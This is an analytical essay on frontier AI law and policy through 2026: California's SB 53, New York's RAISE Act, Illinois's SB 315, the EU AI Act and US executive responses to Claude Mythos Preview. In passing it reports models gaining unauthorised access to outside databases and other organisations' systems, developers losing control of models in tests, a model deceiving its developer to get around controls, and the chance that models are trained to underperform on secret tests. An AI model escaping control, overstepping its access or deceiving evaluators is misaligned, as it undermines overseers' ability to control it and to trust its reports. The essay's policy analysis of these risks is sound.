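Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It has the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as SB 1047, although he had complained about laws that cover only the largest models. The legislature acknowledged in the bill that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need to pass another law.

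SB 53 omits most of SB 1047's stricter parts, including the duties before training, the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the rules for computing clusters. CSIS reports that legislators added mandatory outside audits to a draft in July 2025 and later removed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that earlier drafts let the attorney general update the law's definitions. Under the final version, the state's technology department can only recommend updates to the legislature.

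The main duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

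Each company decides what to put in these policies, and the law then makes them binding. A company that violates its policy faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But it can change the policy as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. Mythos Preview was announced six weeks after its internal deployment, so on a quarterly schedule California might have received its first summary after the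 announcement.

Developers with less revenue still have to publish basic information about a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the section on fines covers only large developers, so the law sets no fine for a well-funded laboratory with little revenue that fails to report an incident.

### New York and Illinois

The first, stricter version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad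 duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to another law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies much of SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California allows 15 days. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules requiring further reports. Developers need the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for reports on internal use. Legislators removed an earlier version's protections for whistleblowers, so the Act has none.

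Illinois adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and have an audit start a year later. The signed text gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, not the 15 days that CSIS lists as the usual deadline.

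The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. These rules address part of Karpf's worry about paid evaluators, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Officials have a right only to a redacted copy of the audit report, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general read the full one.

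Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and to send them monthly updates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nonetheless describes Illinois's whistleblower protections as stronger than California's because of these requirements.

### The measures side by side

In the table, the duties appear in the order in which they start. For the three state laws, they are those of large developers.

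| Measure | Threshold | When each duty starts | Maximum penalty | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological models | Planning: report the run. Later: report security measures and test results | Not set in the order | Reports due whether or not the company released the model |
| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute | Before training: security, shutdown ability, safety protocol. Before use or release: risk assessment, safeguards. Yearly from 2026: audit. After an incident: report in 72 hours | 10% of compute cost, then 30%; also damages and court orders | Same assessment and ban as for release |
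| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Within two weeks of expecting to cross the threshold: notice. For models on the market: evaluation, risk reduction, security. After an incident: report in 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | May not apply if the model never reaches the market |
| SB 53, California (in force) | 10^26 FLOP; revenue above $500 million | Once a run has begun: safety framework. At release: public report. After an incident: report in 15 days | $1 million per violation | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on the company's own schedule |
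| RAISE, New York (from January 2027) | As in California | Before development: disclosure statement. Then as in California, but 72 hours for incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | As in California, but the state must agree to another schedule |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | As in California | Before development: disclosure statement. At release: public report. After an incident: report in 72 hours. From 2028: safety framework, yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | As in New York |

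For a company with €20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million, while California's is $1 million. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $1 million would pay for about five hours on 100,000 chips. The state laws may still affect such a company through bad publicity, or because customers and insurers ask whether it complies, but the fines alone give it little reason to delay a model.

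### Can any of these laws stop a training run?

None of the three state laws requires a licence to train a model. New York and Illinois come closest, because from January 2027 a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the administrative costs. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three people officials can contact. Neither law lets officials reject the statement. A company that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day.

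This register lists companies, while the one that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed would have listed models. Still, both agencies can ask for more information in the statement, so they might be able to add the size and date of planned runs without a new law. They must also publish lists of the developers that have filed, which would show who is covered. Using Epoch AI's public estimates from May 2026, CSIS could identify only xAI and OpenAI as companies that SB 53 would cover. The real number is almost certainly higher, because most developers do not publish their training compute.

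The state laws also give officials no express power to halt a training run that has started. The attorney general can sue for fines, and in New York and Illinois the agency can fine companies that don't file. The European Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market, but the developer could keep training it. Of the six measures, only SB 1047 offered a clear way to stop a run, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge.

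None of these laws follows Schwarz's advice either, since legislators passed them before any AI catastrophe. They mostly require companies to provide information, much as Casper and colleagues recommended. According to CSIS, the strictest American bills failed, and those close to existing industry practice became law. Staying close to existing practice made those bills easier to pass, but it also means a careful company may have to change very little.

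### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check what they say. In the year after the law passed, hypothetical risks became documented ones, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission.

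The study treats several basic choices as part of the law's early implementation, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but they think California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, better reporting of serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. They disclose that one author has since joined the California agency that receives the reports and another has joined Anthropic.

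Two groups assessed what companies did before the law required anything, and their results support the legislature's finding that voluntary reporting was inconsistent. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. Another group graded companies on the voluntary safety commitments they had made in Seoul in May 2024, giving Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. Both groups used their own standards and did not measure compliance with SB 53.

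California's emergency office must produce annual summaries of incidents starting in January 2027. The first may include little about the escapes of 2026, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury, so a developer might not have to report that a foreign spy had copied its best model if nobody had yet been hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

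New York and Illinois copied this definition, so all three states mostly wait for harm before requiring the most useful kind of early warning. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if model weights escaped or were stolen and the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The EU's Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A state could close much of the gap by deleting the words about death and injury from those two parts of the definition, without requiring a licence or delaying any training run.

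## How did governments respond when strong evidence of danger arrived in 2026?

Congress had passed no law on frontier models when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the US government had to respond with its existing powers. Its response is a good test of Dean Ball's argument in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay against SB 1047. Ball wrote that he wouldn't necessarily be shocked if clear evidence of catastrophic risk appeared soon. He argued that lawmakers could then use that evidence to write a more precise bill, and that it would probably also push Washington to act, which he preferred to a law from California.

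Supporters of SB 1047 thought that would be too late. Ball answered that waiting would fail only if three things all happened:

- Models go from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, on the scale of $500 million in damage.
- Nobody keeps those models under control.
- Policymakers stay indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

He found the sudden leap the most believable, because the damage from a cyberattack depends more on the value of the target than on the attacker's skill. He didn't believe in the government's indifference at all. "When it feels threatened, it tends to lash out aggressively," he wrote. During the Covid pandemic the federal government took radical control of the economy within weeks, and he thought it could seize every frontier lab under the Defense Production Act if it had to.

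Failure requires the leap, the loss of control and an inadequate government response. A government can be alarmed and still respond inadequately because it lacks staff, legal powers or reliable tests. In the pandemic, governments acted fast only after the virus had spread. If the leap and the loss of control each have a 50 percent chance, an inadequate response has a 40 percent chance, and the three are independent, the chance of failure is 10 percent. If indifference were the only way to respond inadequately, and had a 10 percent chance, the chance of failure would be 2.5 percent.

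### Did abilities leap, and did companies keep control?

Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a large advance on the UK AI Security Institute's tests but a moderate one on Epoch AI's index. Criminals were already using AI in attacks before it appeared, so models did not go straight from harmless to catastrophic. Even so, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the June executive order from an administration that had consistently resisted such measures, according to an article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary.

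Ball was right that the most capable models would start out closed. He doubted that anyone would spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model and then give it away. He also expected closed developers to monitor their customers and catch those who tried to get around the safeguards. Anthropic at first went further by limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners, adding 150 organisations by early June, according to Fortune (2026).

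Ball did not consider that developers might lose control of models during their own tests, as several did in 2026. Anthropic alone has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of the escapes was a catastrophe, but they suggest he was too confident in closed developers.

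His argument about open-weight models has held up less well. He thought companies like Meta and Mistral would not knowingly publish a model that could cause a catastrophe, and would probably let the government test their models first. By late 2026, the best open-weight model at hacking was Chinese, and it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview.

The government's new testing framework does little about this. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies submit closed models voluntarily, and that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two Chinese families of open models. Ball had conceded that American law could do little about a hostile state that built a dangerous model. That limit applies whether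 a law is passed early or late, so it doesn't favour either side of the dispute about timing.

### Did the US government stay indifferent?

It did not. The table counts days from the announcement of Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 | Company's decision |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on access to models before release | 56 | Executive order; companies may decline |
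| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 | Binding export controls |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 | 80 | Government request |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls on Anthropic | 84 | Agreement with the company |
| 31 July | Date on the finished testing framework | 115 | Voluntary, unpublished |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the Accord | 175 | Voluntary |
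| 30 October | Officials refuse to release the framework | 206 | Exemptions from disclosure law |

Part of the government's quick response depended on an arrangement that officials had made before the strong evidence arrived. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that three more companies agreed to do so in May 2026.

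The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The public might wait much longer, since those partners would get the model first. The order covers only cyber abilities, so it has no equivalent test for a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

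The order also rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a developer could decline to take part, or that the review could be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relied on existing budgets and did not define a covered model.

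### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the government used a compulsory power. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the company received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

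The US government apparently feared that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, which were already known and which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find too. The government had helped test the safeguards before the launch. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

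Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government never published the directive, so outsiders can't check the company's account. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision entirely arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's military contracts, which made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

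The legal basis was doubtful too. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog examined whether giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an export, and called the export rules a "strained fit". A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the list of controlled items, which might have given the Commerce Department a stronger legal basis, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

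In the last week of June, the government let some approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment" for AI companies. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to conditions such as proactively detecting and addressing security problems. The public record doesn't show whether the government had found a real weakness that took 18 days to fix, or had overreacted to a trivial one and then wanted a visible result.

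### Did the voluntary system become a licence?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said it did not think such a process should become the "long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. Officials approved a wider launch, and the model became public on 9 July. Coleman (2026) points out in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that this was about three weeks before officials had finished the framework that was supposed to govern such releases.

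Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though none does alone. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects that a president can now decide in secret who gets a powerful model early. In his hypothetical example, officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart.

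Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block any permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. But courts can protect a company this way only if it is willing to sue the government. Anthropic instead complied within hours and negotiated.

The White House decided not to publish the finished framework. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would get the details. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

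Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Later that month the two sides reached an agreement on producing documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages. Its reasons included national security and commercial secrecy, and officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage".

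Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of withheld records. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. In another 28, nearly all of them emails, officials tell AI companies which partners may have early access to a covered model. The earliest of these is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before the framework was final. When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind the system, the government cited a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld.

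There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn from them, but these reasons don't justify keeping the whole framework secret. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold of computing power or ability, so that developers would at least know whether the government will review their models.

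People who disagree about regulation have objected to the secrecy. In Fortune (2026), Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, said in the same article that a rulebook known only to tech companies doesn't work.

### The Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

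Mascellino describes four layers of protection in the Accord. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord explicitly covers training as well as deployment, so it applies at an earlier stage than most of the state laws. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026) summarized the terms in nearly the same words in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company that ignored its outside auditor would break a promise to the president, who has shown that he can take a model off the market. That threat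 may work better than California's fine of up to $1 million, though its effect depends on which companies he chooses to punish.

The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. A legislator could use the four layers as an outline, but would still have to decide who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, and what happens after a bad report.

### How other governments compare

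Passing a law early is not enough if regulators cannot yet enforce it when the danger arrives. Unlike the United States, the EU had a statute with a published threshold. But when the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, the Commission could not yet have used that statute to do the same.

The British government contributed mainly by testing models. Its AI Security Institute measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. As written, the June directive would have barred the institute's British staff from using Fable 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the directive and the executive order as signs that decisions about access to frontier models were increasingly being made outside open politics. A country that relies on foreign companies for access can lose it without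 having any say.

China's response is clearest in its talks with the United States. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", September 2026). Within days, Trump was dismissing calls for cooperation (The Star, "Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety", 2026). When he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, "The AI arms race has a new front", December 2026). Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on training.

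### Was Ball right?

Ball was right about speed. The executive order came eight weeks after the announcement and the export controls ten days later, well within his range of 6 to 18 months. His remark about lashing out was also accurate. This response is evidence against any 2024 claim that governments would ignore a dangerous model until it killed people.

But Ball had also expected evidence to lead to a better law, and Congress had not passed one by early December, almost eight months after the announcement. Officials instead used a poorly suited export rule, requests that companies were afraid to refuse and a framework that the public cannot read. Anthropic says it had to withdraw a product available to hundreds of millions of people after officials gave it only verbal evidence of a problem, even though waiting is supposed to spare companies clumsy rules.

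An earlier statute would not necessarily have prevented this. SB 1047 was a state bill and could not have stopped the federal government from using export controls. A federal law would have helped only if it had set out when officials may block a model, what evidence they need and how a company can appeal. Anthropic complied with the directive but asked for a process like that in its June statement.

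Ball's own views have changed with events. In a July 2025 paper, co-written before he joined the White House's science office, he and Ramakrishnan proposed statutes covering large AI developers. In May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, he and Kevin Frazier suggested that companies voluntarily give CAISI access to models with important new abilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. The June order was close to that proposal. He has since written that the voluntary programme became compulsory licensing in practice. The government acted quickly, as he had predicted, but in a way he criticises.

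No catastrophe occurred in 2026, so the year shows how governments respond to a warning rather than a disaster. The warning was unusually clear because Anthropic itself announced the danger, other companies soon had similar models, and the threatened computers included the government's own. Officials might respond more slowly to a biological risk that nobody can safely demonstrate, or to a company that keeps its test results secret.

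### What the new Congress might do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026) argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

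The new majority could investigate before it passes any legislation. A committee could subpoena the seven-page framework, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't let officials withhold records from Congress. The White House might still claim executive privilege.

Congress has plenty of drafts to work from. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian leadership. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* that the Senate Commerce Committee also planned to consider legislation. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

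Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. This might appeal to people on both sides of the dispute about waiting, because it would limit a power the government has already used. Trump has less reason to sign it, because he can already restrict models without those limits. A bill based on the Accord might be easier for him to accept. If Ball's 18 months began with the announcement of Mythos Preview, they end in October 2027, about nine months after the new Congress takes office.
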